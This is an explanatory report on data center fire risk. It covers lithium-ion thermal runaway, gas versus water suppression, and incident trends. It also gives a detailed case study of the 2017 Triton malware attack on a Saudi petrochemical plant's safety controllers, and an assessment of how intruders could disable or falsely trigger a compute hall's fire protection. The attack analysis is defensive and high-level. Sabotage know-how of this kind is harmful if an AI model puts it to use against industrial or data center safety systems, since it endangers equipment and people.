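Extinguishing gas can stop the flames around a burning cable, but it does not reach the source of heat inside a failing lithium-ion cell. If part of the cell gets hot enough, for example through damage or an internal short circuit, the materials inside begin to react with each other and release heat. These reactions need no air from the room, and the heat makes them go faster, which releases more heat. This is called thermal runaway. The cell can then heat the cells beside it until they fail in the same way.

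Whether a cell recovers depends on how fast it makes heat and how fast it loses it. Suppose, for illustration, that a cell in a room at 20°C makes 1 watt of heat at 60°C, and that this doubles with every 10°C. Suppose also that it loses 0.1 watts to the surrounding air for each degree above room temperature. With T as the cell's temperature in °C:

heat made = 1 W × 2^((T − 60)/10)

heat lost = 0.1 W × (T − 20)

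The last column of the table assumes that water carries heat away ten times as fast as air.

| Cell temperature | Heat made | Heat lost to air | Heat lost to water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60°C | 1 W | 4 W | 40 W |
| 80°C | 4 W | 6 W | 60 W |
| 90°C | 8 W | 7 W | 70 W |
| 120°C | 64 W | 10 W | 100 W |
| 130°C | 128 W | 11 W | 110 W |

In air, the cell cools down from 80°C but goes into thermal runaway from 90°C. Extinguishing gas barely changes this. If the gas cools the room by 5°C, the cell at 90°C loses 7.5 watts instead of 7, which is still less than the 8 it generates. Water can cool the cell from 120°C but not from 130°C, so even water has to arrive early to save that cell. Water that arrives later can still keep the neighboring cells cool.

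Water is effective because it absorbs a lot of heat. Heating a liter from 20°C to 100°C and boiling it away takes about 2,600 kilojoules. Heating a cubic meter of nitrogen by the same 80°C takes about 97 kilojoules, so a liter of water can absorb as much heat as about 27 cubic meters of nitrogen.

Hot cells can also reignite long after the usual ten-minute holding time for the gas. A photograph published by Asia Business Daily shows a firefighter putting a burnt lithium-ion battery into a tank of water on the night after the Daejeon fire began.

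French investigators reached the same view in BEA-RI's *Rapport d'Enquête Sur l'incendie d'un container de stockage de batteries* (2021), about a lithium battery container that burned in southern France in December 2020. They repeated it in the Strasbourg report, although the batteries there were lead. Inert gas can be useful when the fire is outside the batteries, because it does less damage to nearby electrical equipment. When a lithium battery is in thermal runaway, plenty of water both extinguishes and cools it. A site that protects its servers with gas may therefore need water for its batteries, which is easier to arrange if the servers and batteries are in separate rooms.

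### How the losses compare with those from gas releases

| Event | Equipment lost or affected | Time out of service |
|---|---|---|
| Gas release, Bucharest, 2016 | Servers and storage | About 10 hours |
| Gas release, Sydney, 2020 | From "several servers" to about 700, depending on the account | 27 to 36 hours |
| Fire, Strasbourg, 2021 | One building and four rooms of another | Three to four weeks for most services |
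| Fire, Daejeon, 2025 | 96 systems destroyed and 551 stopped | About two weeks for the 96, by the first forecast |

Three weeks is 504 hours, 14 times the longest figure for Sydney and about 50 times the outage in Bucharest. Uptime Institute's survey found three false discharges for every fire, but three outages at Sydney's longest figure would total only 108 hours, so the fire is still the greater loss. The destroyed buildings and permanently lost files make the difference larger.

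All four events are extreme, though. Most false discharges cause no downtime, and most data center fires are far less severe than the one in Strasbourg. The comparison also favors gas suppression only if gas would have stopped the fires, which is doubtful for SBG2 as built and for a room full of lithium-ion batteries.

### How well does gas work on real fires?

The broadest evidence in favor of gas comes from the companies that install it. FSSA's *Effect of Sound Waves on Fire Safety Systems Protecting Data Centers* reports a survey in which FSSA members indicated that clean agents had put out hundreds of data center fires. The paper also describes a 2018 fire at a large university on the US East Coast, where the campus fire chief said the servers held years of research. The gas put the fire out quickly, and the university lost no data.

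Even allowing for the sponsors' commercial interest, hundreds of cases are good evidence that gas can put out real data center fires. But calculating a success rate also requires the number of fires that gas failed to stop. If gas put out 300 fires, its success rate would be 99% if it failed to stop three others, but 75% if it failed to stop 100.

A count of successes can also overstate the benefit. If half of 300 fires would have gone out by themselves, gas was needed in at most 150 of them. Installers are likely to hear about a release because the cylinders need refilling, but they may never hear about a small fire that went out before the second detector responded.

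The survey result does not separate fires in server cabinets from fires in battery rooms either. A high success rate in cabinets would be weak evidence that suppression works in a room like the one in Daejeon.

### Have data center fires doubled since 2024?

In October 2026, DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reported on a new public register of energy incidents. According to ServerNews' Russian-language report *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026), the register had eight data center incidents for 2024, 20 for 2025 and 19 for 2026 up to that point. The annual number of data center incidents in the register has therefore more than doubled since 2024.

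The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate had been the same in 2024 and 2025, 28 incidents would split at least as unevenly as eight and 20 only about 4% of the time. The bigger problem is that the register includes incidents other than fires. Of its 93 incidents since 2010, 52 were fires or other heat-related events, 18 of them classed as major, and the rest include power failures. ServerNews gives no yearly figures for fires alone, so fires may have risen faster or more slowly than the total.

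The register also depends on what the press covers. An entry on an unrelated accident, Energy Incident Register's *Car crashes into transformer in Khairthal, Rajasthan, causing fire and power cut* (2026), is labeled "provisional", meaning the editors published it from first reports and will recheck it as more sources appear. This method makes recent incidents easier to find than old ones.

The effect was visible within days. The first count had 46 incidents for 2010 to 2023, or 3.3 a year, and 47 for the period since then, or about 17 a year, an apparent fivefold rise. By the time ServerNews published its article, the register had grown to 174 incidents, but only 50 of them dated from 2024 or later. The earlier years now averaged almost nine incidents a year, and the rise had shrunk to about twofold. This problem affects the increase from 2024 to 2025 less, because only three of the 81 added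 incidents were from 2024 or later.

If the number of data centers doubled and each was as safe as before, the number of fires would double too, so a higher count of incidents does not by itself show a higher risk at each site. ServerNews also mentions an Uptime Institute finding from spring 2026 that data centers had become considerably more resilient over five years. Total incidents can rise even while the number per site falls.

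Of the register's 93 incidents, 22 started in UPS equipment and battery rooms, more than in any other source, and 15 in backup generators. The published reports did not identify the equipment in 53 cases, so batteries and UPS equipment account for just over half of the 40 cases with a known source. In June 2026, a fire also started in a lithium-ion battery room at a data center in New Delhi. Uptime Institute (2026) reports extensive damage, disruption to online services and possible data loss.

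## The Triton attack on a petrochemical plant's safety controllers in 2017

In 2017, intruders set out to undermine the protection of a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. They entered its computer network and put malware on the controllers of its safety instrumented system (SIS), the separate equipment that stops a process before it becomes dangerous. The controllers reacted twice by shutting down equipment that was working normally. The malware did no physical damage, but this was the first publicly known attack on an SIS. FireEye, a US security firm that investigated the attack, called the malware Triton. Dragos, another security firm, calls it Trisis, and the US government has also used the name HatMan.

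### From the intrusion to the public reports

Most of the dates in the table come from Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which the US Department of Energy funded.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| By May | Intruders are inside the company's business network |
| About May 29 | They reach a workstation that engineers use to run the plant |
| June 2 | First trip; engineers blame a mechanical fault |
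| About June 9 | The plant restarts |
| August 4, 7:43 p.m. | Second trip |
| August 14 | The company announces that the outage is over |
| Mid-November | Dragos finds a copy of the malware |
| December 14 | FireEye publishes its findings |

The intruders may have arrived well before May. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the US research organization MITRE, says they were in the business network at least a year before they reached the safety system. This may be a mix-up between two sites, because *New TRITON attack* (2019), a memo from the European Union's computer security team, CERT-EU, gives nearly the same figure for another site that the group entered later.

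The June trip stopped part of the plant although everything seemed to be working. According to E&E News, an American energy news service, the company called in specialists from Schneider Electric, which made the controllers. They ran tests on site, took the controller to a laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted while the intruders were still in its network.

In August the engineers on the weekend shift again saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time the company looked beyond the controllers and found unexplained traffic between its business network and the workstations that run the plant. It called in a team from Saudi Aramco, the state oil company and one of its main shareholders, and the team found the malware. Julian Gutmanis, who led the team according to the news service's sources, later described a "state of panic" in which nobody could rule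 out an insider. Aramco's specialists could not find every infection or expel the intruders, so the company hired FireEye, whose Mandiant unit responds to break-ins.

The intruders knew by mid-August that someone had spotted them. They deleted traces of their tools and kept their access even after the company changed its passwords. Some weeks later they broke into a file server to learn how the refinery had responded to the shutdown, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*.

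Analysts quoted by E&E News call the June investigation a missed opportunity. Jeffries and colleagues recommend training operators to consider an attack whenever they look into a fault. The engineers' first conclusion was still reasonable, because needless trips are far more common than attacks and nobody had publicly reported an attack on a safety system. The second trip changed the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant's safety controllers trip for no visible reason once every five years, at random. The chance of another such trip within 63 days of the first is then:

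1 − e^(−63/1,826) ≈ 3.4%

Two unexplained trips in nine weeks therefore suggested a shared cause. That cause could have been a mechanical defect that the engineers had missed in June, but the repeated trips were a good reason to widen the search.

Idaho National Laboratory counts 41 signs of the intrusion that staff could in principle have noticed before the August trip, 14 of them fairly easily. It estimates that the company could have understood the attack in under ten days if it had recognized those signs. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the laboratory knew what to look for when it listed the signs.

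### How much stopped, and at which plant

Accounts differ on how much of the complex shut down in August. The laboratory describes a complete shutdown that lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue, while E&E News writes that only part of the complex went offline. The revenue figure fits the second account better, unless it leaves out most of the loss. The company had sales of more than $9 billion a year, or about $1 million an hour, so $938,000 is less than one hour's average sales.

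In March 2019, E&E News identified the victim as Petro Rabigh, a 3,000-acre complex on the Red Sea. The complex refines oil and makes petrochemicals, so some accounts call it a refinery and others a petrochemical plant. Aramco launched the company as a joint venture with Sumitomo Chemical of Japan. US prosecutors refer only to a foreign refinery, but the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, according to Hart Energy.

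The company attacked was very probably Petro Rabigh, although Jeffries and colleagues wrote in October 2022 that nobody had confidently identified it and that it had not come forward. By then Idaho National Laboratory had already named Petro Rabigh in the title of a study, but the study draws on public reports, so it adds little independent confirmation. Stronger evidence comes from a Saudi financial news site, which reported the end of a "brief outage" at Petro Rabigh on August 14, 2017, four months before the first public reports of Triton.

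### What the malware could have done

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), a notice to industry, describes malware meant to make a safety instrumented system (SIS) stop working or work unsafely. The malware gave the intruders complete remote control of the SIS. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* adds that the system would have looked normal to the people relying on it.

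The controllers protected the plant's burners and its sulfur recovery unit, among other equipment. If a burner's flame goes out, the safety system has to cut the fuel before unburned gas collects and explodes. Sulfur recovery units process hydrogen sulfide, a gas that can kill at low concentrations. A safety system that failed to respond when its limits were exceeded could therefore have led to an explosion or a toxic release.

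Disabling the protection does not cause an accident by itself, because the process also has to go wrong. Suppose that a tank exceeds its pressure limit once every ten years, as in the earlier example of a safety function. If the function had been disabled for the 63 days between the two trips, the chance that the plant would have needed it in that time is:

63 / 3,650 ≈ 1.7%

To cause a disaster on a chosen day, an attacker would also have had to push the process out of its normal range. The investigators took this possibility seriously because they concluded that the intruders had also reached the ordinary control system. Even then, a plant has other protections, such as mechanical relief valves, that malware cannot reprogram.

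Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains why such an attack is hard to repeat elsewhere. Engineers program each safety system for its own plant, so an attacker has to learn which limits matter there and what happens when the system fails to enforce them. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn enough by spying on a network alone. The malware was also tailored to the model of controller in use at the plant, so it posed little immediate threat to other sites, but Dragos warned that other groups now had an example to follow.

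### Why the safety controllers shut the plant down

Each controller had three processors that ran the same program, compared results in every cycle and voted. If one processor's result differed from the other two, the controller treated that processor as faulty, took it out of service and continued with the remaining pair. This voting lets a plant keep running through a random fault, such as a memory error in one processor.

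FireEye found that the controllers began a safe shutdown in August when a check on the program code in their redundant processors failed. The firm called the result a "failed safe state" (quoted in CircleID, 2017). According to Idaho National Laboratory, the incident began with a redundancy alarm on the burner controller. Voting can settle a disagreement over one result, but a mismatch in the program itself casts doubt on every later result. A controller built to fail safe therefore stops the process, as it would after losing power.

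The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware, so the check might not have caught malware without them. Comparing the processors' programs shows whether they match, but not who wrote them. Someone who can change all the processors at once also removes the independence that voting relies on.

The intruders also seem to have improved. In June, the controller detected the malicious code and began an emergency shutdown within minutes, according to Dark Reading's account of the indictment. In August, a revised version had hours to spread to other controllers before the second shutdown.

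Both trips were needless by the usual definition because the process was not in danger. Safety engineers try to reduce such trips, which cost money and tempt staff to bypass the system. But at Petro Rabigh, the second trip led the company to discover the intruders. A controller designed to keep the plant running despite the mismatch would have prevented ten days of disruption, but it would also have left the intruders in place.

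### The key switch

Each controller had a key switch with a run position, in which it carried out its program and could not be changed, and a program position, in which it accepted new instructions. Dragos reported that the victim had left the switch in the program position during normal operation. E&E News found that at least six of the site's controllers were in that position and that the intruders could overwrite only those.

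A key switch works well against remote intruders because no command sent over a network can turn it. Leaving it in the program position saves an engineer a walk to the cabinet before each change, but removes that protection between changes. If engineers change the program for four hours a month and turn the key back each time, the controller is open to changes for 48 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 0.5% of the time. An intruder would have to wait for one of those periods, when an engineer is working on the controller and is more likely to notice something odd.

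The FBI advises plants to formally control the position of each safety controller's key, audit the keys regularly and show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. The alarm is perhaps the most useful measure, because a key accidentally left in program mode causes no other symptom. A correct key position does not stop an insider with access to the cabinet, or an intruder who has already altered the program that an engineer is about to load.

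Schneider Electric's investigators found that the attack relied on a previously unknown flaw in the equipment as well as on the key. Dragos had written in December 2017 that the malware relied on no inherent weakness in the equipment. Schneider Electric fixed the flaw in a new version of the controller in June 2018, but in 2022 the FBI warned that older versions were still in use. Safety equipment often stays in service for decades, and replacing it means stopping the process it protects, so plants that cannot upgrade soon depend even more on the key.

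### Links between the safety system and ordinary networks

Jeffries and colleagues fault the victim for not properly separating the safety system's network from its other networks. An intruder could move from the office network into operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment, and then to the safety controllers.

Plants have practical reasons for connecting the two. Dark Reading's *TRITON Attacker Disrupts ICS Operations, While Botching Attempt to Cause Physical Damage* (2017) reports FireEye's observation that many organizations had done so in the preceding years. Dragos describes the main arrangements and their drawbacks.

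| Arrangement | Effect on daily work | If an intruder reaches the control network |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and control systems share a network | Cheaper wiring and support; operators see safety data on their usual screens | The intruder can reach the safety controllers directly |
| A firewall lets safety data out but no changes in | Operators still see the data; engineers must walk to the safety workstation to change a program | The intruder needs a flaw in the firewall as well |
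| Completely separate networks | The plant cannot use the safety sensors' readings for ordinary control | The intruder has no network path to the safety controllers |

Safety programs should change far less often than ordinary control programs, so walking to the workstation is a minor inconvenience. Losing the sensor readings matters more, because they can help operators run the process well and a second set of sensors costs money. The FBI recommends isolated networks, with a one-way gateway for any application that needs data from the safety system. It also advises plants never to connect the workstations that program safety controllers to any other network.

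Separating the networks would probably have done more to stop this attack early than setting the controllers' keys correctly, because it would have kept the intruders away from the controllers whatever position the keys were in. Correcting the keys is cheaper and quicker, since a plant can check their positions in an afternoon, while separating networks that have shared equipment for years takes much longer.

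### What did the intruders want?

The malware could remotely control a safety system, so the intruders might have wanted to destroy part of the plant, prepare for a later attack, or just stop production.

FireEye's *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework “TRITON”* (2017) contains the best-known judgment. FireEye's Mandiant investigators assessed with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident. Moderate confidence leaves room for another explanation, and an attacker who was developing that ability had not necessarily decided to use it.

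FireEye's main argument was that the intruders didn't need to touch the safety system if they only wanted a shutdown. They already had access to the control system and could have stopped the plant from there, according to the security company Tripwire's summary. Attacking the safety system took more work and made discovery more likely, which makes sense if they wanted to remove the protection that would limit the damage.

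Dragos was more skeptical at first. In December 2017 it considered a shutdown the most likely and easiest result of tampering with a safety system. An unexplained change or trip makes operators doubt the system, and they may stop production until they understand it, as happened in August. But Dragos was assessing what such malware could do in general, and it did not have the files containing the replacement program for the controllers. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Dragos later concluded that the way the intruders targeted the six controllers could have led to major damage and deaths.

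The June trip is the best evidence against the theory that the intruders wanted to shut down the plant. It had already stopped production, and engineers had blamed a mechanical fault, so the intruders could have used the same software to cause another shutdown. Instead they returned with a version customized for the controllers, which ran longer without being noticed. Idaho National Laboratory writes that the intruders "triggered" the malware in August, which could suggest a deliberate trip, but the FBI's explanation that software bugs caused the trip fits the other evidence better.

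Preparation for later use best explains the intrusion. Sources told E&E News that the intruders had meant to keep access to the controllers and wait for the right moment. Their efforts to stay in the network after August fit this account, as does their interest in how the refinery had responded. CERT-EU suggested that groups like this one may be planning for contingencies rather than an immediate attack. FireEye described the activity as consistent with a state "preparing for an attack".

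The intruders could have intended destruction while still only preparing for it. The US indictment charges one of the alleged intruders with attempting to damage an energy facility, and the Justice Department also describes techniques meant to enable "future physical damage". The intruders were most likely building a way to cause destruction at a time of their choosing, but it is unknown whether anyone had decided to use it at Petro Rabigh. Some observers told E&E News that the plant might have been a convenient place to practice before moving on to other targets.

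McAfee's *Triton Malware Spearheads Latest Attacks on Industrial Systems* calls the attackers' goal unclear because the accidental shutdown exposed the operation before it was complete. The uncertainty matters little to a plant's owner, because an intruder who controls a safety system is dangerous even if they only want the option of causing damage later. An intruder who is still learning the system can also cause an accident by mistake.

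### Attribution to a Russian institute

Iran was the first suspect. It had an obvious motive, and the security firm CyberX pointed to it as soon as the attack became public. A hacking group that private analysts link to Iran had also probed Petro Rabigh's network. But Iranian groups had little record of breaking into complicated industrial systems, and Mandiant soon found clues pointing to Moscow.

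On October 23, 2018, FireEye linked the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian state institute known as TsNIIKhM or CNIIHM. Much of the group's activity came from an internet address registered to the institute, and someone had used the same address to read public reports about Triton. One of the group's tools contained a nickname that also appeared on a Russian social media site. FireEye could not rule out that employees had acted without the institute's approval, but thought this less plausible.

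FireEye had high confidence that the institute was involved in the intrusion but said it had no specific evidence of whether the institute built Triton. It inferred only that the institute probably had the necessary expertise. Later summaries omit this distinction. Jeffries and colleagues, for example, write that Mandiant had high confidence that the institute developed the malware.

On October 23, 2020, two years after FireEye's report, the US Treasury sanctioned the institute and said that it had built customized tools that enabled the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Sanctions Russian Institute Linked to TRITON*. The sanctions froze any property the institute had within US jurisdiction and generally barred Americans from doing business with it, as Orrick's *OFAC sanctions Russian government research institution connected to malware* (2020) explains. They probably had little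 direct financial effect on the institute, since a Russian military research center is unlikely to keep much property in the US.

On March 24, 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Justice Department unsealed a June 2021 indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. It charges him with conspiring to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiring to commit computer fraud. The first two charges carry up to 20 years in prison each, and the third up to five. The State Department offered $10 million for information. *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* (Vasquez, 2022) reports that the government unsealed the charges partly to warn companies that Russia was still looking for ways into US infrastructure.

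The charges are unproven, and a trial is unlikely because Russia does not extradite its citizens. The institute had described the center where Gladkikh worked as researching threats to critical infrastructure, which would make its work defensive. The institute did not respond to questions from E&E News in 2019.

Motive is the weakest part of the case for Russian involvement. Russia and Saudi Arabia were on good terms in 2017, and King Salman met President Putin in Moscow about two months after the plant's August shutdown. A Russian analyst told E&E News it was hard to believe that the top of the Kremlin would order an attack on a Saudi plant. The theory that the attack was practice would make the motive much less puzzling, since a group testing its tools might care more about a plant's equipment than its owner. Russian involvement is still very likely, because the technical evidence and the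 US government's later findings outweigh the doubt about motive. Less is known about who ordered the operation.

### A second site and later warnings

After its discovery, the group studied similar refineries in the US between February and July 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them, according to the Department of Justice. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research organization, cites a report that at least 20 US electric utilities had been scanned for weaknesses.

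On April 10, 2019, FireEye reported that the same group had broken into a second critical infrastructure facility using new custom tools. The intruders spent almost a year in the facility's networks before reaching the workstation used to program its safety system. FireEye did not name the facility or its country. The CERT-EU memo does not mention a trip or an altered safety program there, so the second case is stronger evidence of the group's continuing interest in safety systems than of its ability to disable one.

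Defenders have a long time to find an intruder who spends a year in the network, but a stay that long also shows how little many companies can see of their own systems. At the second site, as at Petro Rabigh, the intruders reached the safety engineers' workstation without anyone stopping them.

In its March 2022 notice, the FBI warned that the institute's group was still targeting energy companies around the world. It added that someone could design a similar attack against other makers' safety systems, and that skilled groups would probably keep trying. The notice did not report malware changing an SIS at any other plant.

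Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), a study by the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the nearest later comparison, a group that attacked water and energy organizations in the US and Britain. US agencies have tied the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In late 2023 it was defacing operators' screens with political messages, and it has since moved on to manipulating safety controls. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports that the intruders rewrote control and safety logic, which weakened alarms and left operators unable to see or control their equipment. Unit 42 took these details from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

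The 2026 attacks resemble Triton in their effect on alarms and safety functions, but they needed far less preparation. The targets were ordinary industrial controllers that their owners had left reachable from the internet, and the group needed no custom malware. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders had to cross several networks and use software made for one type of safety controller. Neither account of the 2026 attacks describes a separate SIS like Petro Rabigh's. A small water utility may keep its control and safety functions in a single controller, so an intruder who reaches that controller can change both.

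The newer attacks also targeted many more sites. Kovacs (2026), in *CISA*, reports that CISA knew of more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July 2026, but this count does not show how many safety functions they changed. *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack* (Jones, 2026) reports that an attack officials linked to Iran shut a small British power facility for four days in the same month. That shutdown was less than half as long as the August outage at Petro Rabigh, but it happened during a wave of attacks on poorly protected industrial equipment, whereas Triton was a long operation against a single plant.

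## How far these cases carry over to deliberate damage in a compute hall

The Triton attack showed that an intruder can reach an industrial site's safety equipment. No publicly confirmed attack has done the same in a data center. The accidents show what a needless gas release can do to a compute hall, and a deliberate release would damage the equipment in the same way. There is therefore good evidence about the consequences of an attack, but very little about its likelihood.

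### The public record of deliberate attacks

A search of public sources up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of someone deliberately damaging a data center through its fire or safety systems. The search covered news reports, official incident reports and security companies' research, mostly in English, with some in Korean and Russian. It did not include court archives or a case-by-case check of industry registers, such as the one behind Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026), which documents cyberattacks with physical consequences. It also could not find attacks that the victims kept private. The search would probably have found a famous case but might have missed an obscure one.

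The lack of known cases puts a rough ceiling on how common such attacks have been. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), from a group that studies the environmental effects of war, puts the number of data centers at more than 12,000. If an average of 10,000 were running over the past ten years, they add up to 100,000 years of operation. With s as the share of attacks that become public, the highest yearly rate per site that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no case is about:

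rate = 3 / (100,000 × s)

That is one attack per 33,000 site-years if every attack becomes public, and one per 3,300 if only a tenth do. Both figures are averages, so a well-known AI site in a country at war could face a much higher risk. Past rates are also a poor guide if attackers' interests are changing.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS said that "fire suppression activities" had caused additional water damage in some cases, according to Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the strikes had triggered fire suppression systems, while the article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* attributed the water to firefighters. AWS's wording fits either account, and in both the water was a side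 effect of an attack with explosives.

An accident in Seoul shows why early suspicions of a deliberate release should not count as cases of one. On October 23, 2021, a carbon dioxide extinguishing system released gas in the basement of a new building. Yoo's *Fire Suppressant Leakage Accident* reports that police investigated whether someone had operated the manual control on purpose, and two days later still could not tell. A later trial dealt with faulty workmanship instead. Shin & Kim's *대규모 공사 현장에서 소방설비 오작동으로 사망 및 상해 사고가 발생한 사건에서* (2026), a Korean law firm's account, describes gaps in the pipe joints and parts that did not match the design. The court convicted the subcontractor that installed the system and acquitted the main contractor, the firm's client. The account does not name the building, but the date, basement and gas match. Jeong's *Police Conduct Additional On-Site Inspection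 of Geumcheon Fire Extinguishing Agent Leak Incident* calls the site a "Data Hub Center", but that name does not establish that it housed servers.

Two other sources need similar care. Control Global's *Microsoft Australian East Data Center control system cyber incident* says that control system cyber incidents have damaged chillers, "fried" servers and caused fires in data centers. Its main example is the 2023 Azure failure in Australia, which Microsoft attributes to a voltage sag, and the article's title leaves open whether the event was unintentional or malicious. *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, from the consulting firm BRG, describes an invented attack on a data center's building systems, though it reads like the history of a real one.

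Intruders have destroyed data in other ways. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, cites a report that Ukrainian hackers wiped 300 terabytes of data at a Russian data center in 2024. Its account doesn't mention any fire or safety system.

### How a compute hall differs from a refinery

| | Refinery | Compute hall |
|---|---|---|
| Stored energy | Large amounts of fuel, often hot and under pressure | Batteries and compressed extinguishing gas, with generator fuel elsewhere on the site |
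| Danger to people | Explosion, fire or toxic gas, sometimes beyond the fence | Smoke, or too little oxygen, mostly inside the building |
| Safe state | Usually a stopped process with the fuel cut off | No single state: a fire may call for still air, but running servers need moving air |
| Protection fails while nothing else is wrong | No immediate effect | No immediate effect |
| Protection acts needlessly | Lost production, usually without damage | Possible damage to hard drives and overheating of servers |

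A compute hall stores far less energy than a refinery. Batteries that can run a 1-megawatt hall for five minutes hold 300 megajoules of electrical energy, about as much as nine liters of gasoline, while a single refinery tank can hold 10 million liters. This comparison somewhat understates the energy a fire in the hall could release, because burning batteries also release chemical energy, and cables and plastics add fuel. Even so, a compute hall cannot produce anything like a refinery explosion.

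A refinery also needs its protection more often than a compute hall does. It runs close to dangerous conditions all the time, and its safety instrumented system (SIS) acts when the process drifts too far. A compute hall has no comparable process pushing it toward a fire. An intruder who had disabled the protection at Petro Rabigh might also have been able to disturb the process, but one who disables a hall's fire protection still needs a fire to cause damage.

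The two trips at Petro Rabigh were failures for the intruders, because the plant went to a safe state and the second trip exposed them. In a compute hall, by contrast, a needless activation can itself damage equipment. A safety engineer who moves from a refinery to a data center therefore cannot assume that a protective system does no harm when it activates needlessly.

### A false activation

The evidence is strongest for this outcome. The discharges in Bucharest, Väsby and Sydney show the harm from noise, and the 2017 Azure release shows the harm from lost cooling. None of these releases was malicious, but intent does not change how drives respond to noise or how servers respond to the air around them.

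Triton adds some evidence that tampering can cause a needless activation. The malware tripped the plant twice, apparently by mistake, so an intruder can set off a protective system without fully understanding it. But Triton tampered with a programmable SIS, and most compute halls have releasing panels instead. Whether an intruder could do the same to a releasing panel depends on how the site installed and connected it, and neither Triton nor the accidents provide evidence about that.

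Staff notice a false activation immediately and can start restoring service, which limits the loss. The longest outages from such releases lasted about a day. Investigators may need much longer to work out the cause, because smoke from a bad bearing, a technician's error and an intruder's command can all trigger the same release. A site that assumes every release is an accident could therefore miss an attack, as Petro Rabigh's engineers did in June 2017.

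Insurance may cover less of the loss than a manager expects. BRG notes that property policies generally pay for lost business only after physical damage, and often limit cover for damage caused by a cyberattack. A cyber policy may pay for lost income without damage, but it can restrict cover if the problem began at a supplier. An outage of about three hours would probably be shorter than the waiting period. A deliberate release that overheated servers without breaking them could therefore cost the operator a day's income and bring no insurance payment. BRG sells advice on such claims, but the gap follows from how the policies define damage.

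### Protection disabled before an unrelated fire

Fortune's *Hackers shut down critical infrastructure* (2017) reports that investigators of Triton feared the opposite outcome. The malware is good evidence that someone wanted the ability to disable protection and nearly got it.

The evidence for the consequences in a data center comes from fires that involved no intruder. SBG2 in Strasbourg had no automatic extinguishing, so its fire shows roughly how much can be lost when protection is absent. Triton is evidence that an intruder could disable protection, but no documented case combines deliberately disabled protection with a loss of that size in a data center.

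The chance that an unrelated fire would start while the protection was off is small. In Uptime Institute's 2017 survey, 11% of respondents had ever had a fire. If each of them had run one site for ten years, the yearly rate would be:

−ln(1 − 0.11) / 10 ≈ 1.2%

At that rate, the chance of a fire over 63 days, the time between the two trips at Petro Rabigh, is about 0.2%. The earlier refinery tank example gave 1.7% for the same period. If staff test the whole fire system once a year and the fault begins at a random time, the fault lasts six months on average, and the chance of a fire in that time is about 0.6%. Many of those fires would be small enough to go out by themselves or for staff to put out by hand.

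Fires are not spread evenly over the year, however, because maintenance can start them, and people also switch protection off during maintenance. The Daejeon fire began during the removal of aging batteries, according to Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025). A disabled fire system would be far more dangerous during a week of battery work than during an ordinary week.

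On these figures, an attack is more likely to cause damage through a false activation than through a fire without protection, but the fire would cost more. A manager who looks only at likelihood would neglect the fire, even though its expected loss could be close to that of a false activation if the fire were costly enough. For example, if a false activation were certain and cost $5 million, a 0.6% chance of a $500 million unprotected fire would carry an expected loss of $3 million.

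### What an AI hall stands to lose

AI training clusters depend much less on hard drives than the banks and exchanges in the best-known accidents. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a training run on up to 16,000 graphics processors, with 240 petabytes of storage on solid-state drives in 7,500 servers. Nvidia's specifications for the DGX H100, an AI server with eight graphics processors, also list only solid-state drives. Designers choose them for speed, because slow storage leaves thousands of expensive processors idle.

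Data centers still use hard drives where capacity matters more than speed. *Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training* (Zhao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta kept large amounts of training data for its recommendation models on hard drives. Archives and backups often use them too, so many sites with AI servers probably have some. A discharge in the AI hall cannot shake drives in another building. But if the drives are in the hall, losing them could stop a training run by cutting off its data, even if every processor still works.

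How a discharge affects processors is less well documented. The noise tests by Siemens, Dutta and Bolton's group measured hard drives, so they do not establish a sound limit for graphics processors. A chip has no head to keep on a track, so the same kind of failure is very unlikely. Other devices without a known hard drive may still be at risk, because several firewalls also stopped after the 2014 discharge in Sydney, and the account does not explain what failed inside them. Heat from a loss of cooling is a better-supported danger to processors.

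A stopped training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's state. This is a familiar problem. During 54 days of training, Meta's run was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times, or nearly eight times a day, mostly by faulty hardware. Each processor saved up to 4 gigabytes at a checkpoint, so the largest checkpoint for 16,000 processors is:

16,000 × 4 GB = 64 TB

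Saving a 64-terabyte checkpoint takes about half a minute at the 2 terabytes a second that the storage could sustain. Checkpoints can therefore be frequent, and an abrupt stop should erase hours of work rather than months, provided the checkpoints survive. A checkpoint kept only in the same hall could be lost in a fire along with the processors, but it is small enough to copy to another site.

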